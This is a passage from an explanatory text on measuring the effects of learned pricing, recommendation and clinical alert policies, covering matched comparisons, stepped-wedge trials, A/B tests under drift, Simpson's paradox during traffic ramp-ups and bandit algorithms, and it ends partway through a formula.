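In July 2018, a team at Alibaba began using a learned policy to set real prices on Tmall, the company's online marketplace for brands and retailers. *Dynamic Pricing on E-commerce Platform with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) reports that the team could not run an ordinary A/B test because it was illegal to show different customers different prices at the same time. Switching all customers back and forth between two pricing rules would have avoided this problem, but the team instead divided the products, leaving some to the learned policy and others to managers who set prices by hand.

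The policy used reinforcement learning, a method that adjusts a decision rule according to the rewards its decisions bring. It set each product's price once a day, using the product's recent prices, sales and visitor numbers, its reviews, and the state of similar products. Learning from scratch could have lost a lot of money, so the team first trained the policy on past sales and the specialists' pricing decisions.

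Liu and colleagues looked for comparison products of the same brand and category with similar sales behaviour, which they called "simi-products". They measured revenue or profit per visitor to a product's page, because large swings in traffic would have hidden any effect of price on total revenue.

The first field test covered a clearance season. The learned policy priced 500 luxury products, mainly handbags and clothes with about ten items of each in stock, while managers priced 2,000 similar ones. Both groups kept their everyday prices for 15 days. Then the clearance began, and for another 15 days the policy chose among nine discount levels. The published figures are rescaled, so they show relative performance but not amounts of money:

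| Average per visitor (rescaled) | Days 1–15 | Days 16–30 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, learned policy | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| Revenue, managers | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Profit, learned policy | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| Profit, managers | 0.06 | −0.04 |

Difference-in-differences gives a gain of 0.06 for revenue and 0.20 for profit. The profit gain is so large because the managers often priced below cost. The learned policy also cut its price below cost on day 26, and revenue and profit per visitor then rose for the rest of the season. Liu and colleagues attribute this rise to the price cut.

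The two groups' identical averages in the first fortnight are reassuring, but they only cover shopping at everyday prices. Parallel trends would also require the groups to respond alike to a clearance sale, and handbags that sell equally well at full price may not do so at half price. The managers may also have wanted to clear the stock before the season ended, in which case profit per visitor is an incomplete measure of how well they did.

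The second test covered everyday consumer goods, with 1,000 products under the learned policy and 3,000 similar products under managers. Liu and colleagues compared the groups on a year-on-year index:

index = revenue per visitor today − revenue per visitor 365 days earlier.

The one-year gap accounts for seasons and annual promotions, and the comparison between groups accounts for other changes that affected both. Over 30 days the learned policy averaged 5.10, on a scale where the managers averaged 1.00. The team then randomly split the 1,000 products between this policy, which chose among 100 price bands, and a second learned policy that could set any price within a range. Over the next 30 days the first policy scored 5.03 and the second 6.07, again with the managers at 1.00.

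A score of 5.10 means that revenue per visitor grew over the year by about five times as much as in the managers' group, not that revenue was five times as high. If the managers' products went from 10.00 to 10.10 yuan per visitor, a score of 5.10 means a rise of 0.51 yuan under the learned policy. From the same starting point, the learned policy would then earn about 4% more per visitor than the managers. If the managers' products had instead gained a whole yuan, it would earn about 37% more. The index alone is not enough to determine which figure is closer to the actual advantage.

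Some good evidence supports the comparison. When the same two groups of everyday goods were under one pricing policy, their indices averaged 1.00 and 0.99 over 30 days, so a gap of 5 to 1 is hard to attribute to ordinary drift. Some products had coupons during the second month, which affected less than 10% of revenue, and the team continued because the similar products still seemed to move together.

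Matching on brand and category can't rule out that the 1,000 products differed in some way that began to matter later, such as better placement in search results or a rival product going out of stock. Matching may also have made interference worse. Two shampoos from the same brand are good candidates for parallel trends, but they are also close substitutes, so a lower learned price on one can take sales from the other. Those lost sales would then count as evidence for the policy. The random split avoids the selection problem, but it compares only the two learned policies with each other.

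*Context-Based Dynamic Pricing with Online Clustering* (2019) describes another Alibaba test, in which researchers randomly chose 40 of 390 slow-selling products on Tmall Supermarket for a learned pricing policy and left the other 350 on Alibaba's existing one. Revenue per customer grew more in the group of 40 on 26 of 30 days. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of products matched on brand and category, but the days are not independent trials. The same 40 products appear in each, so a lucky draw would help the learned policy every day. Random choice also doesn't stop customers from substituting one product for another.

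### Randomising the order of a rollout

An organisation that intends to launch everywhere can still let chance decide who goes first. In a stepped-wedge design, every unit starts on the baseline. At regular intervals another randomly chosen unit, or group of units, switches to the new policy, until all of them have it. For four regions and five periods, the values of W(i, t) would be:

| Region, in random order | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Period 5 |
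|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A manager can no longer give the policy to the fastest-growing region first. But the order alone does not remove drift, because the learned policy is more common in later periods. In the table, the average period is 4 for cells with the learned policy and 2 for baseline cells. If conversion rises by 0.3 points per period everywhere and the policy has no effect, average conversion will still be 0.6 points higher under the learned policy.

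The analysis therefore uses the regression given earlier, with a term β(t) for each period. These terms account for the rise shared by all regions, and the estimate of τ comes from periods when only some regions have switched. For outcomes such as death or survival, analysts fit a version of the regression that estimates odds or relative risks.

A single τ also assumes that the policy's effect is constant from the day it starts, but the effect of a learned policy may change as the policy keeps updating. When region C switches, the regression compares it partly with A and B, which switched earlier. If the policy is still improving in A and B, the regression treats some of that improvement as a shared trend and understates the policy's effect.

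Hospitals use this design for decision systems because it is often easier to switch a whole department than to show alerts for some of its patients and hide them for others. *Clinical Decision Support for Septic Shock in the Emergency Department* (2025) reports a trial in four children's emergency departments over five 10-week periods. Machine-learning models identified children at high risk of developing septic shock, a dangerous fall in circulation caused by infection. Departments switched in random order from a silent version of the system to one whose alerts clinicians could see, and the analysis adjusted for department and period. The researchers expected the alerts to increase the share of children treated before shock began.

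Across 1,331 eligible visits, Kosmidis and colleagues found that 39.0% of children received early treatment with visible alerts and 38.9% with silent ones (adjusted odds ratio 1.07). Visible alerts also had no material effect on shock or the time to antibiotics. These results depend on both the alerts and how clinicians responded to them, so they do not show that the models predicted badly.

A stepped-wedge trial in 35 Mayo Clinic hospital units tested software that ranked patients who might need an interpreter, so that staff could prompt those patients' nurses. *Harnessing health information technology to promote equitable care for patients* describes a plan for units to switch to the software at 60-day intervals. Kosmidis and colleagues report that 44% of patients had an in-person interpreter under the new system and 41% under the old one. Those percentages alone give an odds ratio of about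 1.13. After adjustment for period and unit, the odds ratio was 1.40, with an interval from 0.98 to 2.00, which is consistent with either no effect or a substantial one.

Such trials need many units to detect modest benefits. Hughes-Gooding, Baggio and colleagues calculated in *Sample size requirements and intra-cluster correlations for stepped wedge cluster randomised trials* that a trial in 50 intensive care units, each with 45 eligible admissions every two months, would have an 81.6% chance of detecting a 2.7-point fall in mortality. With only four departments, the one randomly chosen to go first could also easily be one that was already improving.

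The period terms also do not remove events that affect only some units. The SCREEN trial tested a sepsis alert based on a fixed rule in 45 hospital wards, which switched to the alert in nine random groups over ten two-month periods. *Statistical analysis plan for the Steppedwedge Cluster Randomized trial* notes that some wards were assigned to COVID-19 patients during the trial. β(t) would absorb a general rise in deaths during the pandemic, but not a rise confined to those wards.

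A staged rollout without randomisation or period terms can come close to a before-and-after comparison. *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Kim, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) covers 164,761 admissions at three South Korean hospitals that introduced DeepCARS, a learned alert system, on different dates. The rate of cardiac arrest on the wards was 0.79 times its earlier level, with an interval from 0.65 to 0.96. The main model adjusted for season but not for calendar year, because admissions with and without the system overlapped only from 2023 to February 2024. Any general improvement in care between 2022 and 2025 would therefore make the system look more effective than it was.

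Kim and colleagues also matched admissions within the same hospital and year. The estimate for cardiac arrest was then 0.73, but the interval widened to 0.40–1.32. For deaths, the estimate was 0.71 (interval 0.57–0.89). Matching by year narrows the time gap but doesn't close it, because within each hospital every matched patient without the system was still admitted before the switch and every patient with it afterwards. A randomised stepped-wedge trial of the same system recruited patients at four larger hospitals from April 2025 to March 2026. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* gives 2027 as the expected date for submitting the trial's first results to a journal.

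## Randomising users between the two policies at the same time

In an A/B test, both groups arrive over the same weeks, whereas in a rollout the people who get the new policy mostly arrive later than those who don't. The shop assigns each October visitor at random to the baseline or the learned policy, and visitors who return during the test keep the same policy.

### Why shared shocks cancel

Let the learned policy receive a constant share p of visitors. In period t, n(t) people visit. The baseline would convert a share m + s(t) of them, where m is its usual level and s(t) is the effect of everything outside the policy, such as the season or a rival's outage. The learned policy adds τ. The expected averages over the whole test are

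learned group = Σ p n(t)[m + s(t) + τ] / Σ p n(t) = m + S + τ

baseline group = Σ (1 − p) n(t)[m + s(t)] / Σ (1 − p) n(t) = m + S,

where S is the average shock, weighted by traffic. The p cancels in the first line and the 1 − p in the second, so both groups have the same S, and subtracting leaves τ.

Suppose the shop has 200,000 visitors in October, splits them evenly, and a rival's website fails halfway through the month:

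| | Visitors per policy | Baseline | Learned policy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–15 October | 40,000 | 10.9% | 11.4% | 0.5 points |
| 16–31 October | 60,000 | 11.9% | 12.4% | 0.5 points |
| Whole month | 100,000 | 11.5% | 12.0% | 0.5 points |

Randomisation would work even if the outage had started on launch day, when the regression on a single series fails. Nobody at the shop needs to know about the outage. But p, the probability of assigning a user to the learned policy, must stay constant. If the shop raised it on 16 October, the learned policy would get a larger share of users in the good fortnight than it had before, which would make it look better than it is.

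The same random assignment balances the mix of users. If 60% of October's visitors are returning customers, the expected share is 60% in both groups, whatever it was in September. With 100,000 visitors in each group, the two shares typically differ by about 0.2 percentage points by chance. If returning customers convert 8 points better than new ones, that gap changes the measured difference in conversion rate by less than 0.02 points. Randomisation also balances characteristics that nobody recorded, which reweighting can't do.

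A shock can raise the two groups' conversion rates by different numbers of percentage points. If the rival's outage raises both rates by a fifth, from 10.0% and 10.5% to 12.0% and 12.6%, the difference grows from 0.5 to 0.6 points. The larger estimate correctly measures the policy's effect during the outage, but it may not apply once the rival is back.

### Drift as noise

Drift also makes the estimate less precise. Chance may put slightly more evening visitors into one group, and if evenings convert better, that group looks better too. Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Non-stationary A/B Tests*, reduce this noise after the test has finished. They cut the test period into short slices, compare the two groups within each slice, and average the results:

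estimate = Σⱼ (nⱼ / n) × (learned average in slice j − baseline average in slice j),

where nⱼ is the number of visitors in slice j and n is the total. To see what this gains, let μ₁(t) and μ₀(t) be the average outcomes under the learned policy and the baseline at time t. In large samples, n times the variance of the estimate is

- Var(μ₁)/p + Var(μ₀)/(1 − p) + noise, for the simple difference between the groups
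- Var(μ₁ − μ₀) + noise, for the sliced estimate.

"Noise" is the scatter of individual outcomes around the average for their time of arrival, and it is the same in both lines. If the two policies' results rise and fall by the same amount, the gap between them is constant, so the first term of the second line is zero.

Wide slices still contain some drift, and very narrow ones may contain nobody from one of the groups. Wu and colleagues prove that the method reaches the lowest possible variance in large samples if the number of slices grows with the number of visitors, but more slowly than the square root of that number. The proof also assumes that visitors keep arriving throughout the test and that average outcomes change smoothly apart from occasional jumps.

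They simulated a one-week test 100,000 times at each of several sizes, using patterns from a large e-commerce company. Slicing by day, a common practice, cut the mean squared error by 3% at most. Finer slices cut it by 39% with about 250 visitors and by 63–67% with 2,000 or more. In the largest simulation, with 64,000 visitors, each slice lasted about 40 minutes. Changing how visitors were assigned worked as well or better. Each visitor was paired with the next to arrive, and one of the two, chosen at random, got the learned policy. The simple difference between the groups then had an error 61–68% lower.

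The example shop would gain almost nothing from any of this, because whether a particular visitor buys is mostly unpredictable. The difference between the two halves of October accounts for about 0.02% of the simple estimate's variance. The method helps when arrival time explains much of the variation between individual outcomes, as it might for delivery times in a city with a bad rush hour.

With a constant split and independent visitors, an analyst who ignores time still gets a valid confidence interval, though it is wider than necessary. The interval becomes invalid if the split changes while outcomes drift, because the simple estimate is biased and more traffic doesn't remove the bias. It can also be invalid when the same people contribute several observations each. Ten visits by one customer carry less information than visits by ten customers, so treating them as equivalent makes the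 interval too narrow. *Large Scale Longitudinal Experiments* (Lal, Fischer and Wardrop, 2024) suggests estimating the uncertainty by resampling whole users, with all their observations, instead of single observations.

### An average over the test window

An A/B test estimates the average effect over the days it ran, with busy days counting for more. Suppose the shop's learned policy adds 0.3 points on weekdays and 1.0 at weekends, with equal traffic every day. The average effect over a full week is 0.5 points, but a test from Thursday to Sunday would estimate it at 0.65. The shop can avoid this error by testing for whole weeks.

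A sale is harder to deal with because it can change the policy's effect. Suppose the shop takes 20% off everything for three days of a two-week test, and traffic triples. The choice between 10% off and free delivery hardly matters on those days, so say the policy's effect is zero during the sale and 0.5 points otherwise. The other 11 days supply 11 of every 20 visitors, so the estimate for the fortnight is 0.5 × 11/20, or about 0.28 points. This is correct for that fortnight but little more than half of the effect the shop should expect in a quarter without a sale.

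Real tests often cover unusual weeks. Rawat describes a one-week A/B test at the Chinese marketplace Taobao, in which a learned policy for recommending new items raised their sales by 18.03%. The test began on 26 January 2021, 17 days before Lunar New Year. A single week of pre-holiday shopping is weak evidence that the gain was typical, though it may well have been.

Short tests also contain too many frequent users. Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *On Heavy-user Bias in A/B Testing*, give the example of a website with 100 people who visit every day and 100 who visit on half of all days. A one-day test includes about 150 of them, and two-thirds are daily visitors. If Δ is the true effect per user per day and the test lasts k days, the error is approximately

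bias ≈ f(0) × Δ / k,

where f(0) measures how common people who almost never visit are. Doubling the length of the test therefore only halves the bias. If users' daily chances of visiting are spread evenly between 0 and 1, f(0) equals 1, and a 14-day test overstates the effect by about 7%.

Wang and colleagues correct for this by leaving out each day in turn and recalculating:

corrected = k × full estimate − (k − 1) × average estimate with one day left out.

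In a simulation with a true effect of 0.333, the ordinary estimate was 0.022 too high and the corrected one 0.002 too low. When the simulated users also responded less as the novelty wore off, the correction reduced the error from 0.037 to 0.013. The method assumes that the new policy doesn't change how often people visit, but discounts easily could. Wang and colleagues recommend checking whether both groups were active on the same number of days.

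The total gain during the test is unaffected, because people who stayed away contributed nothing to it. The error comes from multiplying the gain per participant by the number of people on the customer list. In the one-day example, 150 of the 200 people listed took part, so multiplying by 200 overstates the total by a third.

The mix of customers also changes as the period gets longer. Suppose the shop has 100,000 regulars who come every fortnight and 100,000 occasional customers, each with a one-in-five chance of coming in any fortnight. Regulars make up 83% of the people in a two-week test but only 57% of those who visit over a quarter. A policy that uses past visits probably works best on regulars, so the two-week result would overstate its benefit.

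*TEA-Time* (Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues, 2026) tries to estimate a tested effect in another period by multiplying the original effect by a ratio that reflects how conditions have changed. The ratio can come from another comparison that ran in both periods. For example, if one page layout's advantage over another fell from 0.4 points in October to 0.2 in January, the learned policy's 0.5-point effect in October becomes an estimated 0.25 points in January. The ratio can also come from the change in one version's average outcome, such as the baseline's conversion rate. Both methods assume that time changes the results of every version in the same proportion.

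They tested this on headline experiments from the news site Upworthy, after grouping similar headlines together. They used one test from January 2014 and one from February to predict the effects in other months of that year. Predictions from repeated comparisons had a correlation with the later effects of 0.97 for the February test and −0.87 for the January test, so the January predictions tended to rise when the effect fell. Predictions from a single version's average had intervals about a third as wide, but correlations of only −0.12 and 0.26. The shop would do better to repeat its test in January, or to keep a control group for months.

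### Testing whether the effect changes

An average can hide effects that differ between users or change over time. Lal and colleagues construct four datasets in which the average effect is zero. In the first, the policy affects nobody. In the second, it helps some users and harms others. In the third, it does harm at first and good later. In the fourth, the effect varies both over time and with the date on which people first encountered the policy. They also warn that early estimates describe very active users, because those users show up first.

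To look for a change over time, the shop can estimate a separate effect for each week:

Y(i, t) = φ(t) + τ(t)D(i) + error(i, t).

D(i) is 1 if visitor i gets the learned policy and 0 otherwise, φ(t) is the baseline's average in week t, and τ(t) is that week's effect. The test asks whether this fits significantly better than the same equation with a single τ. Suppose each policy gets 25,000 visitors a week for four weeks, and the estimated effects are 1.1, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.0 points, each with a standard error of 0.29. If different people visit each week, a simple version of the test is

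Q = Σ (weekly effect − average effect)² / 0.29² ≈ 7.85.

If the effect were constant, Q would exceed 7.81 in only 5% of tests, so this is borderline evidence of a decline. The overall estimate is still 0.5 points, but the policy may have added nothing by the fourth week. With this much traffic, the test would usually fail to detect a steady fall from 0.7 to 0.3 points.

A significant result doesn't identify the cause, because the shop randomised visitors between policies but could not randomise the weeks. The novelty may have worn off, the audience may have changed, or the policy may have changed as it learned. Rawat reports a case of the last kind at Facebook, where a learned policy decided which notifications to send. At first it performed the same as the control, then it improved as it retrained each day on data from its own decisions. A test that stopped after the first few days would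 have found no benefit.

When the effect changes during a test, its average over the test is a poor estimate of the current effect. *Learning Across Experiments and Time* (Li, 2025) therefore pools data only from comparable periods and experiments. *Adaptive A/B Testing under Nonstationary Dynamics using State-Space Models* (Shao, Wei and Wang) models the effect as drifting during the test. In simulations, this gave considerably more precise estimates than averaging over time.

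### YouTube's recommender

YouTube published a series of live tests in 2019 that show how hard it can be to get from A/B results to a total gain. Rawat explains that the learned policy was one of several systems that nominated videos, and that a separate model then ranked the nominations. The policy learned from choices that earlier recommenders had made, so videos those systems often showed were over-represented in its training data. An "off-policy correction" weighted each recorded choice by the new policy's probability of making it, divided by the old system's. Since YouTube shows several videos at once, a further "top-K correction" multiplied this weight by

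K × (1 − π)^(K − 1),

where π is the new policy's probability of choosing the video and K was 16. The factor is close to 16 for a video the policy rarely picks and close to zero for one it almost always picks. Training therefore gives more weight to promising videos that are not yet first choices.

| Change tested | Effect on watch time |
|---|---|
| Adding training data from a 5% slice of traffic with more varied recommendations | +0.07% |
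| Adding the off-policy correction | No significant change (videos viewed rose 0.53%) |
| Adding the top-K correction, with K = 16 | +0.85% (videos viewed fell 0.16%) |
| Reducing K from 16 to 1 | −0.66% |
| Loosening the limit on large weights | −0.52% |

Each successful change went into the production system, which then served as the control for the next test, so the gains of 0.07% and 0.85% should not be added to credit the learned policy with 0.92%. The later gain depends on what was already in place, and no test compared the finished policy with the recommender YouTube had before the series began. Setting K to 1 removes the top-K correction, so the fourth row is roughly the third in reverse, yet the two figures differ. Chance, the date or a change in the training data could explain the difference. Both models kept training during the tests, so the results may also contain symbiosis bias,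 an error that arises when each policy learns from data the other produced.

Meta tested a learned policy for bidding in advertising auctions directly against its original bidding rule. Rawat reports two one-week tests, each covering about 50 billion ad impressions. The policy improved Meta's performance metric by 0.17% (interval 0.05–0.30%) in the first test and 0.16% (0.03–0.27%) in the second. Both tests used the same control, so the second is a check on the first.

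*Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval* (Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues, 2026) extends YouTube's correction to sequences of recommendations. The method beat standard training on recorded music-listening data, but it was not tested live.

### Checks for a broken test

All of this assumes that the random assignment and the records work properly. An A/A test checks this by giving both groups the same policy, so any difference is due to chance or a fault. If there is no fault, about one comparison in 20 should appear significant with 95% confidence intervals. If many more do, something is wrong with the assignment, the records or the calculation of the intervals. *Assign Experiment Variants at Scale in Online Controlled Experiments* (2022) describes an A/A test that exposed two faults in a company's assignment algorithm. The groups were not the intended sizes, and a user's group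 in one experiment was correlated with their group in others. The second fault matters because another team's experiment could then affect one group more than the other.

A sample-ratio mismatch occurs when group sizes don't match the planned split. *How to Measure Your App* (2020) lists incorrect assignment, lost usage data and data processing errors among the causes. Suppose the shop assigns 100,000 visitors to each policy, but the learned policy makes the page load more slowly. As a result, 2,000 visitors who would not have bought anything leave before the page records them. If each group makes 11,500 purchases, the baseline's conversion rate is 11.50% and the learned policy's is 11,500/98,000, or 11.73%. The apparent gain of 0.23 percentage points comes entirely from the unrecorded visitors.

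A chi-square test shows that group sizes of 100,000 and 98,000 are too far apart for an even random split. The test adds up (observed − expected)²/expected for the two groups. With 99,000 visitors expected in each, the total is 20.2. A fair draw would produce a mismatch this large less than once in 100,000 tests, so the shop should find the fault before it looks at conversion. Recording visitors at the moment of assignment, before the page loads, would have prevented this fault.

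The usual chi-square threshold is valid for a single check, so a shop that checks every day will eventually get a false alarm. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* provides a version of the test that allows continuous monitoring. A simpler remedy is to make the threshold stricter. *Enhancing External Validity of Experiments with Ongoing Sampling* (2025) reports that daily checks of a nine-day experiment found no mismatch after corrections for repeated testing. The researchers also found no significant difference between the groups in characteristics measured before the experiment.

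Faults can remain even when the two groups are equal in size. If the software fails to record some purchases under one policy, the visitor counts still match, so the shop should also compare its test records with its payment records. It should compare page speeds under the two policies too, because a slow page can reduce sales. That loss should count as part of the policy effect only if the delay would remain after launch. An A/A test run beforehand would not reveal either problem if it arises only under the new policy.

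Some faults in random assignment go unnoticed for years. Upworthy ran its headline tests from 2013 to 2015, but researchers did not report until 2024 that a caching problem had affected assignment for more than six months of that period. Whole blocks of visitors could receive the same headline, so Parikh and colleagues excluded every test from 25 June 2013 to 10 January 2014.

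## Tests in which the traffic split changes

An ordinary A/B test is safe from drift only while the traffic split stays constant, but companies often change the split. They first give a new policy a small share of users, in case it has a bug or puts customers off, and then raise that share in steps. During this ramp-up, drift can affect the two groups differently even though assignment is random.

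### A policy that wins both weeks and loses overall

Take a fresh set of numbers. A shop has 100,000 users a week. Its learned policy serves 10% of them in week 1 and 50% in week 2, when conversion falls sharply under both policies:

| | Learned policy: users | Learned policy: conversion | Baseline: users | Baseline: conversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 10,000 | 11% | 90,000 | 10% |
| Week 2 | 50,000 | 6% | 50,000 | 5% |
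| Both weeks | 60,000 | 6.83% | 140,000 | 8.21% |

The learned policy wins by a full point each week, but on the pooled figures it loses by 1.38 points. Five-sixths of its users arrived in the bad week, against just over a third of the baseline's. If five-sixths of the baseline's users had also arrived in week 2, the baseline would have converted 5.83%. The pooled difference therefore splits into

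6.83 − 8.21 = (6.83 − 5.83) + (5.83 − 8.21) = 1.00 − 2.38.

The policy effect is 1.00 point, and drift accounts for the other −2.38 points. This is Simpson's paradox, in which one option does better within every group but worse in the combined totals.

More generally, let n(t) be the number of users in week t and p(t) the learned policy's share of them. The weight of week t in each pooled average is

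learned policy: n(t)p(t) / Σ n(t)p(t)

baseline: n(t)[1 − p(t)] / Σ n(t)[1 − p(t)].

The two weights differ whenever p changes. The usual checks for a broken test won't detect this difference, because the assignment works and the group sizes are as planned.

The error can also exaggerate the new policy's gain. If the two weeks came in the opposite order, so that conversion rose during the ramp-up, the pooled rates would be 10.17% for the learned policy and 6.79% for the baseline. The apparent gain would be more than three times the true one, and a team is less likely to question a result it was hoping for.

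Experimenters at Microsoft ran into this problem and warn in *Seven Pitfalls to Avoid when Running Controlled Experiments on the Web* that gradual ramp-ups make it easy to pick the wrong winner. Lathia (2017) quotes an account of a test in which the new version had a much larger share of users on the last two days. Those days counted for more in the new version's average clicks per user, which made it look worse than the control.

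### Correcting the comparison

The simplest remedy is the sliced estimate, which Wu and colleagues used to reduce noise and which here also removes the bias from the changing split. Each slice is a period in which the split is constant. The average of the within-week differences, weighted by traffic, is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.0 point.

Analysts can get the same answer by weighting each user by the inverse of the assignment probability, a method that also serves to estimate policies nobody has tested. If Y is 1 for a user who buys and 0 otherwise, and n is the total number of users,

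estimate = (1/n) × [Σ Y/p(t) over learned-policy users − Σ Y/(1 − p(t)) over baseline users].

Each of the learned policy's 1,100 purchases in week 1 counts ten times, and each of its 3,000 in week 2 counts twice, for a weighted total of 17,000. The baseline's weighted total is 9,000/0.9 + 2,500/0.5 = 15,000. Dividing by 200,000 users gives 8.5% for the learned policy and 7.5% for the baseline. This weighting and the within-week average agree exactly only when the group sizes match the plan. If chance puts 10,100 users in the learned group in week 1 instead of 10,000, the weighted total rises even at the same conversion rate, but the within-week average doesn't change.

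A third option is to use only the final period, which gives 6 − 5 = 1 point. In this example, dropping week 1 makes the estimate more precise. The 95% interval is 0.72 to 1.28 points for week 2 alone and 0.65 to 1.35 for the traffic-weighted average of both weeks. Week 1's difference is noisy because only 10,000 users saw the learned policy that week, yet the average gives it half the weight.

Fiez and colleagues derive the most precise weights for the case where the gap between the versions never changes. Each period's weight is proportional to

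1 / (1/n₁ + 1/n₀),

where n₁ and n₀ are the two group sizes. Week 1 then gets 26% of the weight and week 2 gets 74%, and the interval narrows slightly to 0.73–1.27. But a learned policy's advantage may well change. If it were 2 points in week 1 and zero in week 2, the average effect would still be 1 point, but these weights would give about 0.5 and the final week alone would give zero.

Experimenters can also avoid the problem through the test's design. *Simpson's Paradox*, a help page from the testing software company Optimizely, advises anyone who wants a different split to pause the experiment, duplicate it and start the copy as a new one. Changing the share of all traffic that enters the test does not cause the paradox. The example shop could have enrolled 20,000 users in week 1, divided them evenly, and left the other 80,000 on the baseline outside the test. The learned policy would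 still have served 10,000 people, so the risk would have been no greater. If the shop had then enrolled everyone in week 2 with an even split, the pooled figures would have been 6.83% and 5.83%, which differ by the correct 1 percentage point.

### Users who come back

The formulas above treat each week's users as new. In practice, many are returning users, and a shop usually keeps them on the policy they had before. A 50% split in week 2 then applies only to users new to the test.

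Suppose that 60,000 of week 2's users had also visited in week 1. Of these regulars, 6,000 still have the learned policy and 54,000 the baseline. The other 40,000 users are newcomers and split evenly. Regulars make up 23% of the learned group in week 2 but 73% of the baseline group. If regulars convert at 8% and newcomers at 3% under either policy, the week 2 averages are 4.15% for the learned group and 6.65% for the baseline group. The learned policy appears to lower conversion by 2.5 points, although it has no effect and the comparison stays within one week. Weighting everyone by week 2's 50% probability of getting the learned policy would not help, because the regulars' probability was 10%.

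*Changing assignment weights with time-based confounders*, a 2020 post on the Unofficial Google Data Science Blog, recommends grouping users by the period in which they first entered the test, comparing the policies within each group, and weighting the differences by group size. In the example, the groups contain 100,000 and 40,000 users, so their weights are 5/7 and 2/7. The difference within each group is zero, which is the correct result.

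Returning users are an even bigger problem for an analysis that uses only the final period. If only the day of the week matters, a final period of at least seven days is enough. But when every visitor enters the test, the people who first enter in the final period are those who didn't visit earlier, so few of them are frequent users. The bias is smaller if the test enrolled only a small part of the traffic at first, because most of the frequent users have then not yet entered when the final period begins.

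The post's example is a fantasy-football site testing a page meant to sell premium accounts. In a simulation with 2 million users, the new page worked better for frequent users and the old one for infrequent users, who tended to arrive later in the week. With 10% of users on the new page throughout, the old page correctly had the better pooled average. When the share rose to 50% halfway through, the new page had the better pooled average, even though it was worse overall. The changing split caused this error in the same way as in Simpson's paradox, though the example isn't strictly a case of the paradox because neither page won in both groups.

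### Letting an algorithm set the split

A bandit algorithm changes the split automatically during the test, sending more users to whichever version has done better so far in order to lose fewer sales to the worse one.

The bandit chooses which policy serves a visitor, and the learned policy, if selected, chooses which offer the visitor sees. Either can be used without the other, since the shop could use a bandit to compare two handwritten rules or test a learned policy with a fixed split. The two are easy to confuse because some learned policies are themselves bandits that choose between offers.

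Thompson sampling, a popular bandit algorithm, updates the traffic split after each user or batch of users. It sets each version's share to the probability that the version has the highest average, given the results so far. The standard form pools all of a version's past results, as if its average never changed. Given the two weeks of results above, it would calculate that the learned policy has practically no chance of being better and send almost everyone to the baseline in week 3. The learned policy would then get almost no new users whose results could correct the mistake.

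On the simulated football site, Thompson sampling usually chose the wrong page. It also brought in fewer premium subscribers than an ordinary A/B test in 267 of 300 runs, even though it was supposed to bring in more.

### Amazon's marketing tests

*Adaptive Experimental Design and Counterfactual Inference* (Fiez, Gamez and colleagues, 2022) describes a marketer who had shown message A on a retail page for a year and used Thompson sampling to test message B. After day 8, the algorithm sent most traffic to A. On day 14, the marketer ran a significance test, which was inconclusive because too few people had seen B. The daily figures later showed that B had done better than A on most days. A's running average was higher only because of when its traffic had arrived, and each new allocation to A made the imbalance worse.

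The team then ran live tests comparing Thompson sampling with a method that split its traffic evenly among the remaining messages and dropped a message once the evidence against it was strong enough. Each method controlled half of the traffic and allocated it among the same messages.

In one test with four messages, the alternative dropped message 1 after two weeks, but Thompson sampling was sending nearly all of its traffic to message 1 by the end. The other three messages had improved from about day 30, but Thompson sampling rarely showed them by then, so their running averages still reflected the earlier, worse period. Message 1's average rose because it was getting most of the traffic when conditions improved. Toward the end of the test, the alternative was getting better results per user than Thompson sampling.

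In another test, Thompson sampling gave most of its traffic to message 2, which had the lowest estimated performance in the half of the test where traffic was split evenly. An analyst running a standard significance test partway through would have concluded that message 2 was a winner. The two halves earned almost identical rewards overall, so the uneven allocation brought no detectable benefit.

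Fiez and colleagues ran dozens of these tests and chose the most instructive ones to publish. These cases are good evidence that the failure happens in production, but not of how often it happens.

For comparing messages, the team proposes the all-traffic total introduced earlier, which it calls cumulative gain. The estimator is

estimated gain of message i = Σₜ r(i, t) / p(i, t),

where r(i, t) is the reward that message i earned on day t and p(i, t) is its assignment probability that day. In the two-week example, these are the totals of 17,000 and 15,000 purchases. The estimate is unbiased even though the algorithm chooses each day's probabilities from earlier results, because it fixes them before that day's users arrive.

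The variance of the difference between messages i and j is approximately

V = Σₜ n(t) × [m(i, t)(1 − m(i, t))/p(i, t) + m(j, t)(1 − m(j, t))/p(j, t)],

where m is a message's success rate that day. Week 1, with its 10% share for the learned policy, contributes 84% of V in the example. An even split among the surviving messages keeps the probabilities from getting very small. To decide when to drop a message, the team uses confidence intervals wide enough to remain valid however often someone checks them. The 2022 version of the algorithm also waited through a "settling period" before dropping anything.

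The algorithm may drop a message early that would have become the best one later. Fiez and colleagues' guarantee assumes that a single message has the highest cumulative gain throughout the test. They defend this assumption by pointing to the stable gaps in their data. A learned policy that starts badly and improves with training would violate it, and the algorithm could drop the policy before it caught up.

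### Bandits that account for the date

Qin and Russo show that a bandit can adapt the split and still cope with drift if it estimates the right quantity. Their "deconfounded" Thompson sampling keeps a separate estimate of each version's average for each day of the week, or for whatever other conditions matter. It then sets

probability of assigning version i = probability that i has the best average over the *whole week*, given the results so far.

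On Monday evening, the algorithm has results for Monday, but its estimate for Saturday is still uncertain. It therefore doesn't drop a version after one bad day, unless the earlier assumptions imply that the days are very similar.

The proof depends on a neat property of these probabilities. If there are k versions and p is the probability of assigning the version that is truly best, the expected value of 1/p is k at every point in the test. With two versions that is 2, the same as under an even split. So the best version continues, on average, to get enough traffic whatever order the days come in. Qin and Russo use this to bound the expected loss per user from choosing an inferior version. Up to logarithmic factors, the bound is

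√(k / precision),

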